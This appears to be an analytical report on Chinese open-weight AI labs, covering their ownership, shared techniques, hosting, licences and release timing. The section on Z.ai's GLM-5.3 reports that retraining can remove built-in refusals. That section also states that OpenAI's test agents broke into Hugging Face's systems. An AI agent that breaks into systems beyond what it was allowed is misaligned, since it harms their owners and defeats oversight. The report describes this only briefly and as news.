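AI agents make cheap models look even more popular when usage is measured in tokens. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so most of the tokens it uses are text the model has already read. OpenRouter found that the average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, 24 times as many as the average human request. In November, agents sent 79% of tokens but made only 21% of requests. A few thousand busy agents can therefore use more tokens than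 a much larger number of people. Closed models still take nearly three quarters of the money spent on the platform, so the split by spending is almost the reverse of the split by tokens.

OpenRouter also misses much of the use of the smallest models, which dominate the download counts. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that many of them run on people's own processors and graphics cards, so no hosting service records their use.

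Large companies' use of the models is harder to see in either kind of data. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's figures leave out the labs' own services, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so much of Qwen's commercial use probably happens there. Airbnb, which has used Qwen for customer service, told Gordon that it runs its Chinese models through approved American providers. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data in their study but judged its users and models too unrepresentative, with a bias towards models that have no other paid service.

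Still, the shift to open weights also appears outside OpenRouter. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August on a competing gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. This supports the general trend but doesn't show which lab benefits most.

### Running a model of 2 to 3 trillion parameters

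An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights would fill 18 of them. A working service needs more chips, since it also has to store every user's conversation and respond at a reasonable speed. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* puts the minimum for Kimi K3, which is the same size, at eight servers with eight chips each.

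At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, those 64 chips would cost $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million a year. A cloud company, a large bank or a national research centre can afford that. Most universities and hospitals can't justify spending that much on one model, and an individual couldn't run it at home.

Most other models on the roster need far less. At half a byte per weight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes up 276 gigabytes and Tencent's Hy4 takes up 387. Both would fit on one server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes. So would the best models from Z.ai, Ant Group, Xiaomi and StepFun. Among the roster's models with published weights, only Kimi K3.1 Pro and the largest Qwen3.8 are too big. MiniMax's M4 will be a third if the company releases its weights.

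An organisation with one server can therefore choose among several labs with similar scores, though its best option is weaker than Kimi. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best model for each level of hardware on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. Limiting the choice to models that fit on one server lowered the top score by ten points, and limiting it to one chip lowered it by 23. If Moonshot stopped publishing, an organisation with one server would lose no model it could run itself.

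Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also surveyed about 1,400 developers on what makes open models hard to use. Infrastructure and computing costs were the most common answer, at 27%, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones.

Hosting companies remove most of this burden by spreading the cost of the hardware over many customers. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, but they don't all offer every model. In November, the largest Qwen3.8 had three hosts besides Alibaba, while Ant Group and StepFun were the only hosts of their own best models. If Alibaba closed its service, Qwen's customers could move to another host the same day, but if StepFun closed its service, its customers would first have to find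 a company willing to set the model up.

### Whether publishing such large weights changes much

A senior machine-learning engineer at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has argued that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that could threaten China's national security. The engineer said the United States has enough computing power but already has stronger models. Cheung and Wang (2026) report the interview in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. They conducted it on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

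The hardware figures support part of this. Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and fewer can retrain it, because retraining takes more memory. Those who adapt models of this class tend to be well-funded companies such as Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on an earlier Kimi model. But the engineer works for a company that publishes weights and has an interest in playing down the risk.

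But the argument is about threats to China, and it is much weaker as a claim about access. A hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one copy of the weights, and those customers don't need their own servers. Moonshot can't cut them off or raise the price that other hosts charge. The customers get most of the practical benefit of published weights, but not the privacy of running a model on their own machines.

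Some harmful uses don't need much computing power either. Renting 64 chips at the same assumed rate costs about $4,600 a day, which a criminal group or a small state could afford. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3, a model about a quarter the size of Kimi, produced working browser exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

The abilities of a large model also spread to smaller ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In 2025, DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. Lambert and Brand count 24.7 million downloads of the smaller model by May 2026, and 24.8 million of the original R1.

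## Owners, investors and techniques the labs share

The nine labs on the roster are separate companies, and only Alibaba and Ant Group come close to having a common owner. But at least seven of the nine are part of Alibaba or Tencent or have taken money from one of them, and some of the strongest models use methods that a rival published.

An owner with most of the votes can order a lab to keep its weights private. A shareholder with 4% can only complain or refuse to invest again, and a lab with other sources of money can ignore either.

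### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and at first funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund. The company took no outside money until June 2026. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Liang put in around 20 billion yuan himself, more than any other investor.

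The investment terms protected Liang's control of DeepSeek. 凤凰网, citing The Information, reports that every outside investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang holds. These investors also gave up their voting rights and agreed to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner.

DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors in a second round in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that they include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. The second-round investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a joint partnership, according to registry records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New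 Fundraiser* (2026).

The 2% and 27% are shares of the money raised, and the investors bought only a small part of the company, so the increase does not amount to a state takeover. The table below converts the money into approximate shares of DeepSeek. A first-round investor's share is its money divided by 400 billion yuan, then reduced by 17.3% because the second round diluted it. A second-round investor's share is its portion of the 17.3% that the second round sold.

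| Investor | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan | Approximate share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 3.7% |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 | 10 | 2.7% |
| All state investors | 1 | 28.5 | 4.9% |
| All outside investors | 30 | 105.5 | 23.5% |

These estimates assume that everyone in a round paid the same price, which would give the state investors together about 5% of DeepSeek. Most first-round investors have no votes, so outsiders could cast at most about 17.5% of the votes, even if every second-round share carries one. Tencent, the largest outside investor, could not outvote Liang on a release even if all the others sided with it.

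Jiang reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Investors who have just bought in at a valuation of more than 600 billion yuan may also want revenue, and Yicai Global reports that the market is now watching for commercial results. But DeepSeek could probably resist pressure from its investors, because it already has their money and Liang, its founder, controls the votes.

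Several of the new shareholders are also rivals. Tencent, Meituan and the social media company Xiaohongshu all publish open-weight models of their own.

### Moonshot

Moonshot has more large technology companies among its backers than DeepSeek had before this year. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), a Reuters report, names Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) also lists the investment firms IDG Capital, HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and CPE. In 2025, Interconnects described Alibaba as a lead investor, so Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is probably much larger than Tencent's in DeepSeek.

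The founders still run Moonshot AI. 财闻's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026), a note on company registrations, lists the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, first among the shareholders. Moonshot has state money too. China Mobile, one of its investors, is state-owned, and 凤凰网 reported in July that a fund linked to China's national social security fund had become a shareholder.

Moonshot's planned listing should make all this clearer, because a Hong Kong prospectus has to name the large shareholders. The company filed confidentially in early September. It first had to dismantle its overseas holding company, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？* reports that Moonshot has since completed its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion, up from $30 billion in June, and plans to list in the first quarter of 2027. It may also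 list in Shanghai, according to Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026).

A dispute over Moonshot's origins could complicate the listing. Yang and the chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, founded the software company Recurrent.ai in 2016 and remain directors of its holding company. Recurrent and some of its investors accuse the two men of setting up Moonshot without the board's permission and misleading investors. The case has been in arbitration in Hong Kong since 2024. Yang denies the accusations and says every director signed a consent form. The two sides were in settlement talks in October.

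The claim is too small to change who controls Moonshot. Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares and wants compensation equal to another 10.5%. A person familiar with the dispute told Reuters that this could be worth more than $700 million at the June valuation of $30 billion. That is a little over 2% of the company today, because later funding rounds have diluted the original shares. Zhu Xiaohu, whose venture capital firm is one of the investors behind the case, told 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper, that he mainly wanted a public apology from Moonshot's president and did not care about the shares. If the dispute affects open weights at all, it will probably do so by delaying the listing and the money it would bring.

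### Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun

Z.ai and MiniMax are both listed in Hong Kong. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, led Z.ai's founding as a spin-off from the university in 2019, and its shares began trading in January 2026. In the first half of that year, it had revenue of 954 million yuan and a net loss of 2.07 billion yuan, so it still depends on investors to fund its models.

Alibaba has invested in both Z.ai and MiniMax. KrASIA's *Has Alibaba’s AI bets started to meet the revenue test?* names both among the investments that lifted Alibaba's interest and investment income to 87.5 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, more than four times the previous year's. In late July, *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba’s strategic investments are paying off* (Chen, 2026) still counted Z.ai's parent company among Alibaba's successes. Alibaba therefore profits when these rivals to its own Qwen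 models do well. Tencent also invested in both labs in 2023.

A listing makes a lab less dependent on any single backer, since it can sell shares to the public. It also exposes the labs to a new shared risk, because a slump in Chinese AI shares would make it harder for all of them to raise money. Z.ai's market value fell from $95 billion in mid-June to $66 billion in early September. 凤凰网 reports that early investors' sales contributed to declines at both Z.ai and MiniMax, and that DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly to prepare for a possible AI crash. Among the leading labs, Moonshot would probably be hurt most by a crash in the next few months, because it is about to list, and DeepSeek least.

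StepFun is another of the startups that Chinese investors and media call the "AI tigers", along with Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and two others. Interconnects noted in 2025 that most of the group had raised money from technology funds. StepFun kept its models closed at first and began publishing them after DeepSeek released R1.

### The in-house teams

Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Ant develop their models in-house. Qwen's team, for instance, works within Alibaba's cloud division. An executive at any of these companies can therefore stop a release without persuading outside shareholders. The four labs also need no venture capital, but each competes for money with the rest of its parent company.

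AI spending has already put pressure on two of these budgets. Alibaba's adjusted operating profit fell 84% in the quarter to March 2026, to 5.2 billion yuan. Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026) estimates that Ant earned 1.2 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2025, 91% less than a year earlier. One bad quarter doesn't force either company to cut back, but if they choose to, they may well consider cutting spending on the models they give away.

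Ant is the hardest of the nine to classify. Bloomberg reports that Alibaba owns a third of it. That is a much larger stake than Tencent's in DeepSeek, but still a minority. Alibaba and Ant also publish competing models, Qwen and Ling. It makes sense to count them as two suppliers when asking who makes the models, and as one when considering the worst case.

### Nine suppliers, eight or three

The table lists investors that have backed at least two labs on the roster. Some may have backed other labs too.

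| Investor | What it is | Labs it has backed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Technology group with its own models | Ant, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Tencent | Technology group with its own models | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Meituan | Delivery company with its own models | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| China Mobile | State-owned telecoms company | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| IDG Capital | Investment firm | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
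| CPE | Investment firm | DeepSeek, Moonshot |

The number of suppliers depends on which of these ties count.

| Way of counting | Suppliers | Labs that count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 9 | None |
| Controlling owner | 9, or 8 if a third of the shares counts as control | Alibaba and Ant |
| Shared technology investor | 3 | Alibaba, Ant, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and DeepSeek |

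In the last row, only Xiaomi and StepFun remain outside the large group. The other three AI tigers on the roster have all taken money from Alibaba or Tencent, so StepFun may belong in the group too, which would reduce the count to two.

Three is much too low an estimate of how many labs can decide for themselves. That count comes from treating every stake as control and grouping companies linked by a chain of stakes. Ant and DeepSeek are grouped together because Alibaba owns part of Ant and Moonshot, and Tencent backs Moonshot and DeepSeek, but nobody could use that chain to make both labs stop.

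A more useful worst case is a single investor that can stop every lab it has backed. If Alibaba had that power, it could remove its own lab, Ant, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, leaving four of the nine: Tencent, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and StepFun. Tencent could also remove at least five: its own lab, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Either group would be a bigger loss than five typical labs, because both include Moonshot and MiniMax, which make the two strongest models that are open or due to be. But where Alibaba or Tencent holds only a minority stake, it would need founders or other shareholders to agree, and DeepSeek's terms show how little influence an investor may get.

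The count by controlling owner is therefore the best of the three for predicting which labs will stop publishing. The count by shared investor is better for identifying labs that might run short of money at the same time.

### Have investors influenced a release?

Shareholder records show who might be able to pressure a lab, but not whether anyone has, since an investor's private request wouldn't appear in them. A contract that gives an investor a say over releases would be stronger evidence, as would a first-hand account of such a request.

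Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro offers some indirect evidence of how independent it is from its investors. The model was far stronger than the open-weight models of two of its backers, Alibaba and Tencent. If either company wanted to protect its own models from that competition, it failed to. But they may not have wanted to, since both own shares in Moonshot, and Alibaba's cloud business can earn money by hosting other companies' models.

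The timing of the labs' move to open weights also suggests that competition mattered more than ownership. Interconnects reports that Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun all started with closed models and began publishing weights after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, so its influence on the other three can't have come through a shared investor. Their own investors may still have urged them to follow its example.

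That pattern is only partly reassuring. If three labs opened their models because a rival benefited from doing so, they could close them for a similar reason, even if they have no owner in common.

State shareholdings matter even less, because the government can regulate every lab in the country and would not need a 5% holding in DeepSeek to stop a release. The holdings do give state-owned companies a financial interest in DeepSeek and Moonshot doing well abroad, which may make officials slightly more reluctant to cut off the labs' foreign users.

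### Designs the labs borrow

Z.ai's GLM-5, from early 2026, is the clearest case of a flagship model built with a rival's method. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that the model uses DeepSeek sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long documents.

Attention is the step in which a model determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it. This takes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the number. GLM-5 accepts up to 200,000 tokens, which would require about 20 billion comparisons each time the model carries out this step. Sparse attention first selects the earlier tokens most likely to matter and ignores the rest. If it kept 2,000 for each token, it would need at most 400 million comparisons, a fiftieth as many. The real saving is smaller because selecting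 the tokens also takes computation.

Z.ai combined this competitor's idea with methods of its own. It trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens and then used slime, its own open-source software for reinforcement learning. At release, GLM-5 scored 50 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, three points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which had been the best open-weight model. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's current model on the roster, is almost the same size, so it probably keeps much of GLM-5's design.

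Moonshot borrowed from DeepSeek more heavily at first. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, largely followed the architecture of DeepSeek V3, including its mixture-of-experts structure and its compressed form of attention. Kimi K3, released a year later, relied on two techniques that Moonshot developed itself. One is Kimi Delta Attention, a type of linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The other, Attention Residuals, changes how the model's layers pass on their results. DoNews reports that K3 can handle a million tokens.

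MiniMax has also worked on reducing the computation needed to process long texts. Its Text-01 model reached a context length of a million tokens in early 2025 by combining ordinary attention with blocks that need less computation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have each published a method for this problem, so a lab that lost access to one group's future work could build on another's.

Labs also copy each other's training methods. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and Interconnects calls it one of the main drivers of R1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a reward r. The training then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

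A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the only right one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores. Older methods often needed a second model to estimate how good an answer should be, but GRPO doesn't. Any competent lab can implement the formula, and DeepSeek can't revoke access to it.

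### Borrowing weights instead of ideas

Some developers also build on another lab's trained model. Skywork, a Singaporean company, stopped training models from scratch. It built its OR1 reasoning model on DeepSeek's retrained version of Qwen. Another Skywork model uses InternVL3, which comes from a group with close ties to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. InternVL3 uses Qwen2.5 as its language model.

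These developers depend on their suppliers much more than Z.ai depends on DeepSeek. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Skywork could keep improving the versions it had, but to get a better base model it would need another supplier or a very expensive training run. A lab that borrows only a design already pays for its own training runs and can continue them. The roster does not include Skywork or InternVL's makers, and counting them as extra suppliers would overstate how many labs can continue without one.

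Using another lab's model can also be a first step towards replacing it. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Tencent was one of the first large companies to put DeepSeek's models into its consumer products after R1 came out. Tencent tested them widely inside the company and began releasing more of its own models in May 2025. In November 2026, Tencent's Hy4 was ahead of DeepSeek's best model on the Progress Index.

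### People

The labs also draw on the same small group of researchers. As an undergraduate at Tsinghua, Yang Zhilin joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later founded Z.ai's parent company in 2019. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, Yang founded Moonshot in 2023.

This tie explains some of what the two labs know, but it gives neither any power over the other. They compete for the same customers, and if Moonshot's listing succeeds they will soon compete for the same shareholders. One university has trained the founders of two of the four labs closest to the frontier, so a change that made Chinese researchers less free to publish or move between jobs could affect several labs at once.

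### Whether shared methods make the supply safer

For the next year or so, shared methods probably make the supply of open weights more secure, because a lab that already knows how to use a published technique needs no further help from its inventor. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, Z.ai could keep using sparse attention in future GLM models.

Sharing has also brought in new model developers. Hugging Face argues that companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan found it practical to build their own models once cheap, strong reasoning models were openly available. In the summer of 2025, Interconnects ranked 19 Chinese labs by their open releases and wasn't sure whether Xiaomi was serious about reaching the frontier. By April 2026, Xiaomi shared first place among open-weight models. It would almost certainly have taken Xiaomi longer to get there without other labs' published work.

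The risk grows over several years, and how much it grows depends on each lab's share of the new ideas. If five labs each contributed a fifth of the useful new methods and one stopped publishing, each of the others would lose a quarter of what it gets from its rivals. If DeepSeek contributed half of the methods and stopped publishing, each of the others would lose more than half.

DeepSeek's slowdown in 2025 gives some evidence of how other labs fare without its new work. Interconnects noted that DeepSeek had been making about one major release a month, then surprised observers by contributing much less after updating R1 in May. Other labs closed the gap during those months with models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. They were still working through ideas that DeepSeek had already published, so this doesn't tell us much about how they would do if it published nothing for several years. But Moonshot's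 own designs for K3 suggest that the strongest labs now depend on DeepSeek less than they did then.

Releasing a model's weights also reveals some of the lab's ideas. Z.ai disclosed few details about GLM-5, but anyone who downloads the model can see its architecture, though not its training data or full training method. If Z.ai kept its next model closed and published no paper, rivals wouldn't be able to study its design, but they could still train their own models. Users wouldn't be able to download the model, and most couldn't train one themselves.

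## How each lab decides whether to publish its best model

Chinese labs give away their best models mainly to win customers, especially foreign ones who would not trust a closed Chinese service. Most of the labs on the roster still do so, but several became more cautious in 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai have sold access to new flagship models for about two weeks before publishing the weights, and Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all put conditions on companies that host their largest models. The models' hacking ability has also begun to affect what the labs release and when. These policies are voluntary, and a lab can change its own with the next model.

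### What a lab gains

Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs the company's product strategy, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's thinking. It showed them that a company could first become famous by giving its model away and then earn money from a paid service and partnerships.

Li's other reason was trust. Without open weights, he said, a Chinese company cannot enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (the interface through which customers' software uses a hosted model). A customer who distrusts Z.ai's servers can run the published weights on American ones, as Airbnb does with its Chinese models. Z.ai gains a user this way, but the American host may keep the revenue.

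American restrictions have strengthened this sales pitch by giving foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models a practical reason to consider it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said in the launch statement, "The path to AGI must never be enclosed by high walls" (Invezz, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the labs' term for AI that can do most of what people can.

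Three years ago, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), Chinese labs published models largely to earn goodwill among developers and did not seriously expect to compete abroad. That had changed by February 2026. Moonshot disclosed that its overseas API revenue had quadrupled since November, and Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% within days of releasing GLM-5. KrASIA reports, citing people familiar with Z.ai's finances, that the company has become the largest Chinese model developer by annual recurring revenue. Both companies' sales grew while anyone could download their best models, but the models also improved greatly in that time, so publishing them can't explain all of the growth.

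Labs that publish their weights also get free engineering from other companies. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced software support for running the model on its Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Unsloth released compressed copies of GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai published it, the smallest of which takes up 217 gigabytes instead of 1,508. Few outsiders improve models of this size by retraining them. The page with Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 37 compressed versions and only three retrained ones.

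Publishing also helps labs recruit. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese business outlet Waves in 2024 that open source was more a cultural choice for DeepSeek than a commercial one, and that it made the company attractive to talented people. Liang controls DeepSeek's votes, so his view matters more than a similar statement from an Alibaba manager would.

### What publishing costs

A company that hosts someone else's model doesn't have to pay for training it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $200 million to develop and its maker expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before replacing it. The maker must add $2 to the price of every million tokens to recover that cost. A rival host can charge $2 less and earn the same profit. If half the customers move to the rival, the maker has to recover the $200 million from 50 trillion tokens, so it must add $4 per million, which makes its service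 even less competitive.

How much a lab loses this way depends on whether anyone else hosts its model. Ant Group and StepFun have no rival hosts for their best models, so they probably lose few sales by publishing. Moonshot has more to lose because Kimi is in greater demand. It can keep some customers by offering better service than other hosts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a version that runs two to three times as fast as the standard one.

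A lab also learns less from its users when they run its model elsewhere. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that current training, which relies on reinforcement learning, favours companies whose own products show them how people use a model at work. Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from how people use their coding tools, but Moonshot can't see what an American company does with Kimi on the company's own servers.

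Investors may eventually lose patience with these costs, especially at Z.ai, which still makes heavy losses. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to struggle to raise money before their closed rivals did, possibly by the end of 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since raised large sums, so the prediction has not come true for them yet. Both could still run short, because each generation of models costs more to train.

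A lab short of money might keep its next flagship closed, but it would then lose the foreign users who came for the weights. It might prefer to delay releasing the weights or charge large hosts, and several labs have already done one or both.

### Which flagships the labs have published

The table compares recent decisions. The licence terms for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026), an article on the news site Forkast. The site appears to use AI writers, so the exact threshold for Alibaba needs checking against the licence itself. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model with almost no conditions.

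| Lab | Model | Weights | Terms for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | Published July 2026 | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Published | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Published 14 days after launch | Hosts with over $10 billion in revenue must pass a security review |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | Promised at launch, without a date | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Published 11 days after launch | Large hosts need a separate agreement |
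| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Withheld | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 2.4T | Published August 2026 | AI services with over $50 million in revenue need a separate agreement |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Withheld | – |

Alibaba has been the least consistent. It published most of the Qwen family but sold its flagship, Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Qwen's technical team wanted to release all the weights, while management cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang say the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud division.

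Seven months later, Alibaba published the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 but required larger AI businesses to negotiate terms. This looks like a compromise in which the technical team got its release and management kept a claim on the revenue. It may not have settled the matter, since Alibaba appears to have held back the weights of the newer Qwen4 Max, at least for now.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed. This is the clearest evidence that the Chinese government does not force large AI companies to publish their models. Park cites a Financial Times report from August that ByteDance was training a model with 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that model turns out well and ByteDance keeps it closed, the best Chinese model may no longer be open.

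Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that closed models would win, but after the success of DeepSeek's R1, the company published its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025. Z.ai also opened its models, while ByteDance did not. The three labs were clearly responding to the same event, but they made their own decisions.

### Selling first, publishing later

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its paid service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. It replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro on 23 October. K3 was Moonshot's newest flagship for 99 days, and its weights were unavailable for the first 11. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were unavailable for 14 of its 101 days as Z.ai's newest flagship.

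A model's maker therefore has no competition from other hosts for about an eighth of the model's time at the top. That period may bring in more than an eighth of the revenue, because interest in a model is usually greatest just after launch. The delay does users little harm while it stays this short. But a lab could gradually lengthen it until it published each model only when the successor was ready, and its open weights would then always be one generation old. Users would notice the lab's open models falling further behind closed ones long before anyone could say that it had stopped publishing.

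Z.ai added more stages for GLM-5.4. At its launch on 23 November, only subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use it. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would open the API after a safety assessment and publish the weights later. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company as saying it must first complete "necessary safety hardening". Z.ai had given a two-week timetable for GLM-5.3 but set no date for GLM-5.4.

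### Licences aimed at large hosts

Z.ai's move away from the MIT licence affects few users directly. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the extra condition applies only to companies that sell access to the model itself and let customers control its inputs, settings or training data, and only if they and their affiliates together have earned more than $10 billion in some twelve-month period. These companies must pass a security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. Companies that build GLM-5.3 into a product for end users are exempt, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash still has an MIT licence.

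Z.ai presents the condition as a security measure, but it also gives the company bargaining power over the largest cloud providers. Yicai reported in October that Amazon had added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service and was sharing revenue with Z.ai based on usage. Amazon is far above the $10 billion threshold. Whether or not the licence led to the deal, it earns Z.ai money from a model that Amazon could have downloaded for free.

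Moonshot has alternated between looser and stricter licence terms. Kimi K2.5 was unrestricted, but DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls K3's licence restrictive. DeepSeek has kept to the MIT licence, and Xiaomi has used it too, so a hosting company that won't accept Moonshot's or Alibaba's terms still has several models to choose from.

Park argues that restrictive licences reduce downloads, but the figures only partly support this. By 1 September, DeepSeek's V4 Flash had 4.65 million downloads under the MIT licence, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 had 38,800 under a restrictive one. But Kimi K3, whose licence is also restrictive, had 2.78 million. V4 Flash is about an eighth the size of the Qwen model and had been out for longer, which probably explains more of the gap between those two than the licence does.

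These conditions affect the labs' finances more than access to the models, since a hospital or university can usually ignore them. If the conditions bring in enough money from Amazon and other large hosts, a lab that would otherwise have closed its models may keep publishing them.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

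Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, but had not expected it to become so much better at exploiting them. Z.ai's model card gives the results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
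| ExploitBench (exploiting real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Fable 5 at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from additional training. Z.ai went from having a modest hacking model to a strong one in about two months.

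During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access and strengthened its protections. It screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own servers, so they don't apply when someone else runs the model. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but retraining can remove them. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would use the published model.

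Z.ai published the weights on schedule on 28 August. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. GLM-5.3 could still write working browser exploits in Epoch AI's October test, so the hardening left much of that ability in place. The delay may have helped more by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux, and it offered to scan open-source projects for free.

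The American labs restrict models with strong hacking skills for longer. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, while Z.ai's restrictions lasted two weeks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would make attacks significantly worse. OpenAI competes with Z.ai and benefits from that argument, but it also has some reason for concern because its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because the safeguards on American models had blocked the work.

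### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

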